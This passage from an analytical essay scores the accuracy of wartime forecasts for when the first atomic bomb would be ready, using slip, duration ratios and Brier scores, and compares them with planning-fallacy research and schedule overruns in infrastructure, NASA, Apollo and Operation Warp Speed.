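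Most of the untested forecasts are about how many bombs would be available. The record therefore supports Groves's judgment of when the first gun-type bomb would be ready, but it provides almost no evidence about whether he could have supplied seven bombs a month.

### Potsdam and the risks of haste

American officials cared about the date of the implosion test for diplomatic as well as military reasons. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) describes entries from two diaries in May 1945. Stimson wondered whether the bomb would be ready when Truman met Stalin in July, and thought it would be the "master card" of American diplomacy. Truman told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, that he wanted to delay the talks until July, when the project would have tested its first device. The historian Gar Alperovitz treats the remark to Davies as evidence that Truman wanted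 to use the bomb as leverage over the Soviet Union. Others, including Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko, deny that this aim had anything to do with the timing of the conference.

If Truman did time the conference by the forecast for the test, delays nearly made the test too late for him. Few scientists at Los Alamos believed they could meet the target of 4 July. In mid-June Oppenheimer told his group leaders that 13 July was the earliest possible date and that a further delay of up to ten days would not be unreasonable. On 30 June the committee coordinating the test chose 16 July to allow more experiments, and two days later the laboratory's leaders settled on 17 July.

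Groves objected to 17 July because the conference was due to open on the 16th and Stimson's advisers wanted the test on the 14th. Oppenheimer consulted his team again, heard about problems with the device, the wiring and the delivery of plutonium, and told Groves on 3 July that the date could not change. Four days later he telephoned to say that the 16th might be possible because preparations had gone faster than expected.

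The pressure may have had more influence on the night of the test. Rain was falling at the test site as the planned time of 4 a.m. approached. Groves and Oppenheimer considered the risks of heavier fallout in some places, electrical failures in the damp circuits and poor visibility for the observation aircraft. They waited an hour and a half, the rain stopped, and they went ahead.

The main risk with the gun-type bomb was dropping it without a full-scale test. In a memoir extract reposted in Isegoria's *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb* (2025), Groves wrote that nobody had ever intended to test it, so he did not regard the lack of a test as a late concession to the schedule.

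On 9 July 1945, much closer to the delivery date, the project's Weapons Committee warned that if the aircraft crashed on take-off, a fire might set off the gun and cause a large nuclear explosion. The committee thought the chance small, but such an explosion could put much of an important advance base out of action. Its members wanted to be certain that Groves knew of the danger before anyone decided to use the bomb in its existing form (reproduced in Atomic Heritage Foundation, 1945). The delivery date did not change. Parsons, who flew on the Hiroshima mission, reduced the danger by loading the gun's propellant after take-off.

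Preparations on Iwo Jima, an island on the way to Japan, fell behind schedule. The project wanted facilities there so that a crew in trouble could land and transfer the bomb to another aircraft. The facilities were due by 1 July, but an officer who inspected the site that day found almost nothing done. The delay did not threaten the date of the first attack, but without prompt action the crew would have had to fly without this safeguard.

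### Whether 1 August was a forecast or a deadline

Gosling and the Department of Energy both call 1 August a deadline. If it was one, meeting it is weaker evidence of foresight, because managers can often meet a deadline by reassigning people and materials.

Groves's wording suggests that 1 August 1945 was a forecast rather than a deadline. In August 1944 he gave it as the date that would apply if implosion disappointed him, and people do not usually set deadlines for an outcome they hope to avoid. In April 1945 he wrote "about 1 August", and in the plan of 24 July he allowed the ten days from 1 August, which would be rather loose wording for a deadline.

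No military operation depended on the date either. The invasion of Japan was not planned until November 1945. Groves wrote in his memoir that he had told Stimson and Marshall it would be a serious mistake to postpone any feasible operation in the expectation that the bomb would be ready to replace it (passage reposted on the blog Isegoria).

The end of the war was a kind of deadline, but nobody knew when it would come. In August 1944 Groves thought that any delay would almost certainly make the bomb too late to use against Germany, and many people doubted that it would be ready in time to use against Japan. This was a reason to finish as soon as possible, and it would have been just as strong if he had given Marshall a date of 1 July or 1 September.

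The project seems to have followed that rule. The gun was ready before its uranium, and the remaining parts reached Tinian within five days of the last piece being finished. There is little reason to think Groves would have held the bomb until August if the uranium had been ready in June. He moved up the date for the next implosion bomb as soon as he gained a few days in manufacture.

Groves made two decisions that made his forecast more likely to come true, though he would probably have made both without a date to meet. He had already arranged for the other enrichment plants to feed Y-12, and in December 1944 he stopped implosion from competing with the gun for uranium. Luck must have helped too. S-50 and K-25 were not contributing properly until March 1945, and nobody could have calculated in August 1944 that the bomb would be ready within a day or so of 1 August 1945.

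By the summer of 1945 other officials were treating the date as firm. Stimson cabled Truman at Potsdam that the schedule was moving so fast that the President's public statement had to be available by 1 August (*Stimson Memorandum to Truman Regarding*).

Groves was less sure than he sounded. In his account of Trinity, which Jones quotes, he recalled his "repeated, confident-appearing assurances" that the project would succeed. Gosling judges that the project's prospects went from doubtful to probable between July 1944 and April 1945, but Groves's date for the gun-type bomb was the same at the end of that period as at the start. Unlike the committee's graded forecast of December 1942, his forecast included no probability, so Marshall could not have told from the date alone how much more likely the bomb was to be ready by then.

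## Scoring the forecasts together

Six of the eleven main forecasts of an atomic bomb were at least seven months too early, and none was too late. The errors were largest in July 1941 and in the spring of 1942. After December 1942, the date officials expected moved by only about seven months in more than two years.

### Slip and duration ratio

The slip is still the actual date minus the forecast date, and the duration ratio counts both times from the day of the forecast:

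duration ratio = (actual date − day of forecast) ÷ (forecast date − day of forecast)

The MAUD Committee approved its report on 15 July 1941 and expected the material for a bomb by the end of 1943, about 29.5 months (899 days) later. The first bomb fell on Japan about 48.7 months (1,483 days) after the approval, a little over 19 months (584 days) past the forecast date. The actual wait was 1.65 times the forecast. Measuring to 24 July 1945, when the uranium was ready, lowers the ratio to 1.64.

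The table compares the forecasts of 1941 to 1943 with the date the bomb was first used, and Groves's forecasts with the date of the event he named. Where a forecaster gave a range or a whole year, the table uses the midpoint.

| Made | Forecaster | Event | Forecast date | Condition | Slip in months | Duration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 1941 | Compton's committee | Enough uranium-235 | May 1944 to May 1946 | Normal development under high pressure | 3 | 1.06 |
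| 15 July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Material for one bomb | End of 1943 | No major unforeseen difficulty | 19 | 1.65 |
| 6 November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | Bombs in significant quantity | November 1944 to November 1945 | All possible effort | 3 | 1.07 |
| January 1942 | Compton | Deliverable bomb | January 1945 | None known | 7 | 1.20 |
| 9 March 1942 | Bush | Completion of the project | 1944 | Faster work | 13 | 1.47 |
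| 13 June 1942 | Bush and Conant | A bomb | Early 1944 | Funds and priorities | 18 | 1.88 |
| 15 December 1942 | Military Policy Committee, summary | Start of production | About New Year 1945 | Highest priorities | 7 | 1.29 |
| 24 June 1943 | Bush | A bomb | Early January 1945 | Date might move either way | 7 | 1.39 |
| 7 August 1944 | Groves, main timetable | First implosion bomb | March 1945 | Experiments go well | 5 | 1.8 |
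| 7 August 1944 | Groves, fallback | First gun-type bomb | 1 August 1945 | None known | 0 | 1.00 |
| 23 April 1945 | Groves | First gun-type bomb | About 1 August 1945 | None | 0 | 1.00 |

The median slip is seven months and the median ratio is 1.29. These figures exclude the programme chiefs' estimate of May 1942 because the June forecast probably came from it, and including both would count one mistake twice.

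The Academy's forecast of three to four years included the actual 45 months, and the range Compton gave in May 1941 included the actual date. A range is easier to hit than a single date, but that does not explain the whole difference. Even a year-long window centred on the MAUD Committee's date, the end of 1943, would have missed by 13 months.

The two measures can rank the same forecast very differently. Groves's main timetable of August 1944 had a slip of only five months, less than most of the others, but its ratio was the second worst in the table because he was forecasting only seven months ahead. The slip matters more to an officer who must have aircraft and crews waiting. The ratio is usually better for judging how well someone understood the remaining work, since a five-month error is easier to excuse in a three-year forecast than in a seven-month one.

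Compton in January 1942, the Military Policy Committee that December and Bush in June 1943 all gave dates close to New Year 1945. Each date was seven months too early, but the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait rose from 1.20 to 1.29 to 1.39. The forecasters had learned a great deal in those 17 months, including that a pile would work, yet the date they gave was no more accurate.

### One large correction

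The early forecasts did not improve steadily. The Academy in November 1941 and Compton two months later were fairly accurate, but Bush and Conant then brought the date forward to early 1944. Compton had scheduled a single bomb for January 1945, but only four months later he was one of the programme chiefs who predicted six by July 1944.

The correction came in the second half of 1942, when the expected date moved back by about a year.

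After that, the expected date changed slowly. In December 1942 the summary for the President put the start of production about 24 months away. By 23 April 1945, 28 months later, Groves expected the first bomb in a little over three months. The expected wait had shortened by about three months for every four months of work, so the date had slipped by about seven months in all. That delay already appeared in the timetable of August 1944, and Groves gave Roosevelt the same early-August date on 30 December 1944.

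The forecast date stayed steady despite large changes to the plans for the enrichment plants and the design of the plutonium bomb, so its steadiness does not show that the forecasters understood the work.

### Scoring the probabilities

Slip and duration ratio take no account of how sure a forecaster was. The Brier score does, by squaring the gap between a stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

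Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

Only a few wartime forecasts included numerical probabilities. In May 1941, Compton reported that Fermi gave a uranium-graphite pile an even chance of success. Compton's committee thought beryllium or heavy water more promising than graphite. By December 1942, according to the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, the physicists agreed that uranium-235 was at least 95 per cent likely to be explosive.

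| Made | Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | Fermi: chain reaction with graphite | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| August 1941 | Scientists quoted by Cherwell: success within two years | 91% | No | 0.83 |
| August 1941 | Cherwell: success within two years | 33 to 50% | No | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| December 1942 | Physicists: uranium-235 is explosive | at least 95% | Yes | at most 0.0025 |

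The scientists did much better at predicting whether something would work than when it would work. Four forecasts are far too few to establish this, but it fits Compton's record, since he predicted the date of the chain reaction well and the date of the bomb less well.

In December 1942, the Military Policy Committee described in words the chances of producing one bomb a month by three different dates. Scoring these forecasts requires assigning each a numerical probability. Production had not reached that rate by any of those dates, so the outcome o is 0 in all three cases.

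Suppose "extremely small", "somewhat better" and "good" meant 2, 15 and 65 per cent. The three scores are then 0.0004, 0.0225 and 0.4225, and their average is 0.148. Nearly all of it comes from the last. Other readings of the same words give quite different results:

| | Cautious reading | Middle reading | Confident reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 June 1944 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Before 1 January 1945 | 10% | 15% | 25% |
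| By 30 June 1945 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Average Brier score | 0.087 | 0.148 | 0.235 |
| Average if the last period had ended on 31 August 1945 | 0.087 | 0.048 | 0.035 |

The bottom row shows how much the result depends on the committee's choice of final date. If that date had been two months later, the forecast for it would have counted as a success, and the confident reading would have scored best instead of worst. A difference of a few weeks in a forecast of two and a half years should not matter that much, so the average score is weak evidence about the committee's skill.

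The score for the earliest date is more informative. Bush and Conant, both members of the committee, had given the President a date of early 1944. Someone who took that date as 80 per cent likely would have scored 0.64. Six months after they gave it, the committee put the chance of production by June 1944 at perhaps 2 per cent, which scores almost 0. Giving up the early date was the committee's main achievement.

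The date of the first bomb needs a separate score. Monthly production cannot start before the first bomb is made, so the committee must have thought a first bomb at least as likely by each date as monthly production. If it put the chances of a first bomb at 5, 25 and 75 per cent, its average score is 0.21. That is worse than the 0.148 for monthly production, because even the Trinity device exploded 16 days after the last date.

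Under the production plan, the schedule in Bush's covering letter, with material for six bombs in the first half of 1945, would have slipped by about three months, a ratio of 1.10. That is a good result for timing, but the Brier score depends on how likely Roosevelt was meant to think the schedule was. The score is 0.64 if he was meant to give it an 80 per cent chance, but only 0.02 at 15 per cent, which is closer to the doubts in the full report.

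### Three years from the start

A baseline for judging the forecasters is someone who knew nothing about uranium and always answered "three years from the start of full effort". If the forecasters did better than this, the difference would be the value of their expertise.

Anyone using the rule has to decide when full effort began, and there are several possible dates. According to Gosling's history for the Department of Energy, no single decision created the project, and Roosevelt's approval of the plants in December 1942 followed from commitments he had made by January of that year.

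| Start of full effort | Date from the rule | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 1942, Roosevelt's reply to Bush | 19 January 1945 | 6½ months too early |
| 17 June 1942, Roosevelt approves the first large plan | 17 June 1945 | 7 weeks too early |
| 17 September 1942, Groves takes charge | 17 September 1945 | 6 weeks too late |
| 28 December 1942, Roosevelt approves the full-scale plants | 28 December 1945 | nearly 5 months too late |

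Even the largest of these errors is smaller than the median slip of the real forecasts. But this comparison favours the rule, because anyone choosing it now already knows when the bomb was ready. A rule of two years from Groves's appointment would have been more than ten months too early, and a rule of four years more than thirteen months too late.

The three-year figure was only partly hindsight. It was the lower end of the National Academy of Sciences estimate in November 1941, and Compton allowed three years in his timetable of January 1942, so Bush and Conant could have kept to it.

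Forecasters in 1941 also could not know when full effort would begin. A fairer version of the rule adds three years to the date of each forecast. It is more accurate than four of the seven forecasts from 1941 and 1942 in the table: the MAUD Committee's, Bush's of March 1942, Bush and Conant's of June, and the December summary's. It matches Compton's forecast of January 1942, which used the same interval. The forecasts of the two American committees of 1941 were much more accurate than the rule because they allowed more than three years.

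The rule would have improved most on Bush and Conant's forecast of June 1942. It would have given June 1945 and missed by less than two months, while they missed by about 18 months. But it would have done worse than the graded forecast in the body of the December report. If we take the end of June 1945 as that forecast's date, the first bomb came only five weeks later.

Expertise did not reliably help forecasters predict the date. This does not mean the experts were not useful, because they also had to judge whether a bomb was possible at all, and a forecast that the work will take three years is worthless if the bomb cannot be built.

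### How much eleven forecasts can show

The eleven forecasts come from about four sources. Bush wrote or signed four, Compton led or made three, Groves made three, and the MAUD Committee made one. The sources also shared information and people. The signatories of the Academy's November 1941 report included Lawrence, later a programme chief, and Warren Lewis, who led the engineering review a year later. Because the forecasts were not independent, eleven errors in the same direction are weaker evidence of bias than they would otherwise be.

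The forecasts also share a single outcome. If further trouble had delayed both bombs by six months, every slip in the table would have grown by six months, although the forecasts themselves would have been the same. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether a 1942 forecast missed because of poor judgment or because of bad luck in 1944.

The Soviet bomb programme offers a limited check. Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion, which surprised almost everyone. He had received many predictions of this event, nearly all of them wrong, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Stalin had put a special committee in charge of the Soviet effort in August 1945, so the three-year rule would have given a date of August 1948, a year too early.

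American officials expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb than it did, but they had overestimated Germany's progress. In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee thought it entirely possible that Germany was six months or a year ahead, when it was never close to a bomb. The Americans' errors about their own bomb were nearly all in the same direction, so a general inability to date atomic bombs explains them less well. The comparison is limited, though, because forecasting a rival's secret programme is mainly a problem of intelligence.

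The record also has a selection problem, because people study these forecasts knowing the project succeeded, and a forecast's final slip can't be measured if nobody builds the bomb. The MAUD date would look much worse judged only by the British outcome. Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, almost nine years after the end of 1943, which gives a ratio of about 4.6. This is too harsh, because Britain joined the American project instead of carrying out the plan, but the much better figure of 1.65 still depends on American money.

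The bomb's success can also influence later accounts of what people believed at the time. In a talk on Fermi and Szilard, Byers (2002) said that physicists in 1944 had little doubt the bombs would test successfully, but Gosling calls the plutonium weapon a long shot that summer. Some physicists may well have been more confident than their managers, but we would need a probability written down before the test to know how confident they were.

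The leaders were much worse at forecasting cost than time, partly because Groves spent money to save time. In its December 1942 report, the committee estimated that the entire programme, including operation, would cost about $400 million. By the end of the war Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, 5½ times as much. The duration ratio for the same report's summary was 1.29.

Some of that spending was insurance from the start against a method failing. Groves told Stimson in April 1945 that the planners of 1942 had expected serious difficulties to force the project to abandon at least one of the three main methods. None had to be abandoned, so the planners had been too pessimistic on this point. But with a fixed budget, they would have needed much more accurate forecasts to finish only seven months late.

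### The argument about lost time

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who worked with Fermi on the first pile, believed the government's early slowness delayed the project by a year or more. He recalled that American work on uranium stalled for about six months in 1940. Officials feared criticism if they spent public money on the advice of a committee that included recent immigrants, and Szilard, Fermi and their colleague Eugene Wigner were all immigrants. The first government grant, in February 1940, was for $6,000, and Columbia University's contract that autumn was for $40,000.

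Wellerstein has similarly suggested that the test device might have been ready by July 1944 if the Americans had been convinced in 1940, rather than 1941, that a bomb was worth pursuing seriously. His condition matters because in 1940 the Americans lacked a persuasive idea of how a bomb would work as much as they lacked money, and they still had no such idea in May 1941. More money in 1940 would probably have led to an earlier first pile, but it is less clear that anyone would have used the money to start designing separation plants.

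Even if Szilard was right, time lost in 1940 does not excuse any forecast in the table. The earliest was made in May 1941 by people who already knew how little the country had done and were estimating the time needed from then on. A delay can excuse a forecast only if it came after the forecast was made and broke a condition it depended on.

There was some delay of that kind. Six months passed between the MAUD report and Roosevelt's reply to Bush in January 1942, and for much of that year the project lacked the priorities it needed. If these delays added a full year, which is a generous allowance, the first bomb would otherwise have been ready in August 1944. The MAUD Committee's forecast would still have been too early, but its slip would fall from 19 months to seven and its ratio from 1.65 to 1.24.

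Without the same lost year, some of the best forecasts would look worse. A bomb in August 1944 would have come 33 months after the Academy's report, three months before the earliest date it forecast. Compton's January 1942 timetable would have been five months too late. Anyone who uses the delay to defend the MAUD date must also accept that the Academy's forecast would have been too pessimistic.

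The physicist Edward Teller blamed a later decision. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, a novelist who had worked for Teller recalls him saying over lunch that Groves made a bad choice in 1942 about how to prepare the uranium, which wasted more than half a billion dollars and delayed the end of the war by about a year. The story is second-hand and comes from long after the war. If Teller meant the decision to drop the centrifuge, his claim depends on the project being able to cure the machines' vibration and then build the tens of thousands that engineers thought a plant would need.

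Teller's claim, if true, would account for a year of the roughly 18-month slip in Bush and Conant's forecast, leaving about six months, because their plan of June 1942 included a centrifuge plant. It would not account for any of the slip in the Military Policy Committee's forecast, because the committee had already dropped the centrifuge when it made that forecast in December.

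## What experiments and project records show about predicting one's own work

The median wait for the bomb was 1.29 times as long as forecast. Psychologists have measured how late students finish essays and theses, and management researchers have measured delays in building dams, railways and power stations. By their figures, most of the wartime ratios are ordinary, and the one easiest to compare with other large projects is fairly good.

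### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. The best-known experiments are in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), for which Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. The students also gave one date assuming everything went as well as possible and another assuming everything went as poorly as possible. They took 55.5 days on average.

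| Prediction | Average days predicted | Actual time ÷ predicted time | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 2.03 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 1.64 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 1.14 | 49% |

Fewer than half the students finished by their own worst-case date. The averages also understate how long the students took, because they leave out four who had still not submitted two semesters later. Still, students who expected to take longer generally did, so the predictions had some value.

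The ratio for the students' best guesses, 1.64, is almost the same as the MAUD Committee's 1.65. The match is a coincidence, but the students' result shows that people can be wrong by this much even when they aren't working with an untried technology or trying to persuade a government.

In a second experiment, students expected to finish pieces of academic work in 5.8 days on average and took 10.7. They had been 74 per cent sure of meeting their dates, but only 37 per cent did. Students told in advance that the study would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest. In a third experiment, students thought aloud while predicting. About 71 per cent of their remarks concerned plans for the task, 7 per cent past experience, and 3 per cent things that might go wrong.

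Deadlines had more effect on when students finished than on when they expected to finish. In the second experiment, students with an outside deadline had an average of 12.9 days to finish. They predicted 5.9 days and took 11.0. A forecast date can therefore turn out right because people work to meet it, even if they are poor at forecasting.

Buehler and his colleagues also asked 123 observers to predict when another student would finish a computer assignment, given the student's own prediction and the deadline. The students predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers were less optimistic but no more accurate, because they erred about as far in the other direction. Cherwell was a similar observer, and he gave the bomb lower odds than the scientists did. His forecast was better than theirs, but a habit of doubting other people's dates would have misled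 him on a project that finished on time.

### Later experiments

Later researchers have found the same optimism in many personal, academic and work tasks, and *Backward planning* lists several of their studies. But *Self-regulation of time*, a review of research on students, notes that researchers disagree about whether people generally underestimate or overestimate. Part of the disagreement probably comes from mixing predictions of how long a task will take to do with predictions of when it will be finished. Someone can judge correctly that a job needs ten hours and still finish a week later than predicted because other things got in the way. The wartime forecasts were of finishing dates, for which the evidence of optimism is stronger.

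*The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* (Katt, Tawfik and colleagues, 2021) compared nine surgeons' estimates with the actual times of 759 operations. The surgeons underestimated the total time in the room by 17.3 per cent, but not their own operating time. The rest of the time depends largely on other people, such as anaesthetists and nurses. Compton likewise forecast the timing of the physicists' first pile more accurately than that of the industrial work that followed.

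Psychologists also disagree about why people underestimate how long their work will take. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* sets out a rival explanation, that people remember past tasks as shorter than they were and so predict too little time for the next one. This may be right for essays, but it cannot easily explain forecasts of the first atomic bomb, because nobody had built one before.

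Remedies have had mixed results. A 2004 study reported that students overcame the fallacy by listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam, but *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) failed to reproduce the effect. In two studies with 322 people, *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020) found that those who knew they usually finished late made predictions just as optimistic as anyone else's. In four more studies, with 1,425 people, some participants recalled how late their similar projects had been and used this to predict the next one. Their predictions were less biased in three of the four.

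### How late large projects run

Friesdorf had borrowed that method, reference-class forecasting, from the planners of large public works. It starts from the results of comparable past projects before considering what is special about the new one. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), its first practical use was in 2004, when the British government adopted it for large transport projects.

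Much of the data comes from the Oxford researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues. In *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) compared the actual and planned time from the decision to build until the project began operating. An overrun of 65 per cent in their figures is a duration ratio of 1.65.

| Type of project | Projects in the sample | Average schedule overrun | Share that ran late |
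|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 39 | 0% | 22% |
| Power transmission | 50 | 8% | 12% |
| Roads | 963 | 20% | 71% |
| Tunnels | 56 | 22% | 50% |
| Wind power | 53 | 22% | 64% |
| Bridges | 51 | 23% | 74% |
| Coal, oil and gas power | 124 | 36% | 76% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 42% | 80% |
| Rail | 308 | 48% | 80% |
| Nuclear power | 191 | 65% | 93% |

Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that fast, modular projects do best and slow, made-to-order ones do worst. A solar farm repeats one panel thousands of times, so its builders soon learn how long each takes to install. Two of the bomb's plants, Y-12 and K-25, also repeated one unit many times, but nobody had built that unit before, and a fault in one was likely to be in all of them.

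A few very long delays pull the averages up. Dams overran their schedules by 42 per cent on average, but the median overrun was only 27 per cent.

Space missions may resemble the bomb project more closely than roads or dams do. *How to Solve Big Problems* (2022) gives an average schedule overrun of 57.2 per cent for 122 NASA missions, about nine in ten of which were late. All 15 SpaceX missions in the comparison were late, by 39.8 per cent on average and 28.8 per cent at the median. The median SpaceX mission therefore took 1.29 times as long as planned, the same ratio as for the bomb forecasts.

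Software projects seem to overrun less on schedule than on cost. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) cites an earlier study of 72 projects at 23 organisations, which overran their schedules by an average of 22 per cent and their budgets by 67 per cent. Few projects of any kind meet both targets. In the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), Alexander Budzier reports that half of more than 22,000 projects kept to their budget, but only 8 per cent were both on budget and on time.

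### Doubts about the data and the motives

Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, objects that other researchers cannot check Flyvbjerg's results because the underlying databases do not appear to be open. Chapman instead used public records of all 138 major road schemes that England's highways agency completed between 2001 and 2016. The typical scheme cost 2.4 per cent more than planned, and 42 per cent came in on or under budget. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the average cost overrun for roads at 24 per cent.

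Part of that gap comes from comparing a median with an average. In a study of 620 Norwegian road projects that Chapman cites, the average cost overrun was 7.9 per cent and the median 2.0. Chapman's own figures cover cost, not lateness, and are for English roads, which are about as routine as public works get. They do not refute the large overruns of nuclear plants, but they are a good reason not to assume that every kind of project runs badly over, or treat an average from a private database as exact.

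Flyvbjerg and Budzier's explanation is also open to dispute. They blame optimism, which they call self-deception, and political bias, which they call deliberate deception. They reject honest error as the main cause because they find that estimates are systematically too low and that dams have overrun by about the same amount for 60 years. *How to Solve Big Problems* likewise attributes SpaceX's lateness more to strategy than to faulty judgement.

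Deliberate underestimation is difficult to prove, because an overrun shows that an estimate was too low but not what the estimator believed. The students had no funding at stake, yet they were about as wrong as the builders of nuclear plants. Choosing between projects can also produce overruns even when every estimate is honest. If ten teams make estimates, some too high and some too low, and a government picks the project that looks quickest, it will probably pick one whose team guessed too low.

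The wartime record also leaves it unclear whether the programme chiefs believed their own forecasts. They gave Conant their date of July 1944 in private, so their optimism was not just for the President's benefit. But each chief also wanted Conant to approve his method, and so had a reason to sound optimistic to him too.

### Apollo, Warp Speed and the nuclear aircraft

Unlike most roads and power stations, a crash programme gets top priority for a country's money and engineers. It usually tries several approaches at once to finish as early as possible.

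On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. Apollo 11's crew landed on 20 July 1969 and returned four days later, with five months to spare. Kennedy's date allowed more time than the engineers' own. In April 1961 Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's work on large rockets, had told Vice-President Lyndon Johnson that a crash programme could reach the Moon in 1967 or 1968. The landing came about 19 months after the middle of that range. A fire that killed three astronauts in January 1967 had stopped crewed flights for more than 20 months, but NASA could still meet the public date because that date left room for delays. It was also a deadline that Congress paid heavily to meet.

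On 15 May 2020 the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a safe and effective Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, earlier than promised, but the government did not deliver the 300 millionth dose until about the end of April 2021. In early December officials expected 20 million Americans to have had a first dose by the end of the month, but about 3 million had.

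The forecast of the first vaccine was impressive, but it was easier to make than the bomb forecasts of 1941 and 1942, because one of the successful vaccines had been in human trials since March 2020. In that respect, the forecast was more like those Groves made in 1945, when the factories were already running.

The Air Force began work on a nuclear-powered aircraft in 1946. A study group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 1948 that developing one would take about 15 years and $1 billion, but planners in the early 1950s hoped to fly a test aircraft in about 1957. Engineers ran jet engines on the ground using heat from a reactor, and a bomber carried a working reactor on 47 flights without drawing power from it. Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power.

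| Programme | Goal | Date promised | Result | Duration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, von Braun's estimate | Moon landing | 1967 or 1968 | 20 July 1969 | 1.23 |
| Apollo, Kennedy's goal | Landing and safe return | End of 1969 | 24 July 1969 | 0.95 |
| Warp Speed | First authorised vaccine | January 2021 | 11 December 2020 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Warp Speed | 300 million doses | January 2021 | About the end of April 2021 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
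| Nuclear aircraft | First flight | About 1957 | Cancelled in March 1961 | None |

The nuclear aircraft is the weakest match of the three. Its 1957 date was for planning rather than a public promise. The programme's funding and aims also changed repeatedly, so its defenders could say it never got a real crash effort. The bomb's forecasters attached conditions about priority for the same reason. But a government is more likely to keep supporting a programme that is making progress, so a lack of support can result from technical failure as well as cause it.

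### Selection by success

People who want a new crash programme usually cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and rarely the nuclear-powered aircraft or the 1970 resolution in which Congress called for the conquest of cancer by 1976. Programmes become famous largely because they succeeded, so a list of famous ones leaves out most of the failures and makes forecasts look more accurate than they were.

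The effect can be large. Suppose nine programmes each set a date, five finish with duration ratios of 0.95, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and governments cancel the other four. The median for the five that finished is 1.3. If a cancelled programme counts as later than any finished one, the median for all nine is 1.8. With one more cancellation, the median could not be calculated.

Nobody seems to have a full list of crash programmes, so their failure rate is unknown. The table above can't be used to estimate it, because the nuclear aircraft was chosen as an example of failure. Wartime bomb projects are a slightly better sample. Germany and Japan both investigated a bomb and neither came close, although both spent far less than the United States.

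Selection affects the ordinary records too. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's figures for dams come from completed projects, and an abandoned power station has no final overrun to measure. The thesis students' averages also leave out the four who had not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records.

### Where the bomb stands

*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a study for a Swiss energy foundation, reports schedule overruns for 200 nuclear projects, of which 177 were power stations and the rest were waste stores. Half overran by more than 40 per cent, and a fifth by more than 104 per cent. The overruns on the bomb forecasts can be ranked against these figures.

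| Forecast of the bomb | Duration ratio | Nuclear projects with a larger overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, August 1944, gun-type bomb | 1.00 | about 95% |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 1.07 | 85 to 90% |
| Compton, January 1942 | 1.20 | about 80% |
| Military Policy Committee, December 1942, summary | 1.29 | 70 to 75% |
| Bush, June 1943 | 1.39 | 55 to 60% |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | 1.65 | 35 to 40% |
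| Bush and Conant, June 1942 | 1.88 | about 30% |

Nearly a third of the nuclear projects had forecasts at least as bad as the worst of these wartime forecasts. Forecasts for parts of the programme were less accurate than those for the whole. The forecast for Y-12's first working racetrack, at 2.18, would be among the worst fifth of forecasts for the nuclear projects.

The fairest comparison is with the December 1942 summary, because the Swiss study measures each project from the final decision to build, and Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants 13 days after the Military Policy Committee signed its report. The 1941 forecasts came before anyone had decided to build, and Groves made his when the plants were already standing. Measured against the December forecast, the bomb kept to its schedule better than about seven in ten nuclear projects. It also did better than the average NASA mission,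 with a ratio of 1.57, and slightly worse than von Braun's estimate for Apollo.

So the bomb's delay was ordinary, and fairly mild for something so new. But delays at nuclear power stations are a lenient standard for a wartime programme with the highest priorities, because the builders of most stations had to deal with regulators and lenders and could not take steel and skilled workers from other industries.

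The bomb's cost was much less typical than its schedule. The programme cost 5½ times the estimate of December 1942, an overrun of about 450 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of the nuclear projects overran their budgets by more than 427 per cent. Even after a generous allowance for wartime inflation, the bomb would rank in the worst tenth for cost, though it ranked in roughly the best third for time.

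The same study shows how a reference-class forecast would have changed the date. This method involves finding similar past projects, working out how far they overran, and lengthening the new estimate accordingly. From Roosevelt's approval on 28 December 1942 to New Year 1945 was 735 days. Half of nuclear projects overran by 40 per cent or less, and adding 40 per cent gives 1,029 days, or late October 1945. Adding 104 per cent, to be 80 per cent sure of allowing enough time, gives early February 1947. The October date is 11 weeks too late, a smaller error than that of the committee's summary, which was seven months too early.

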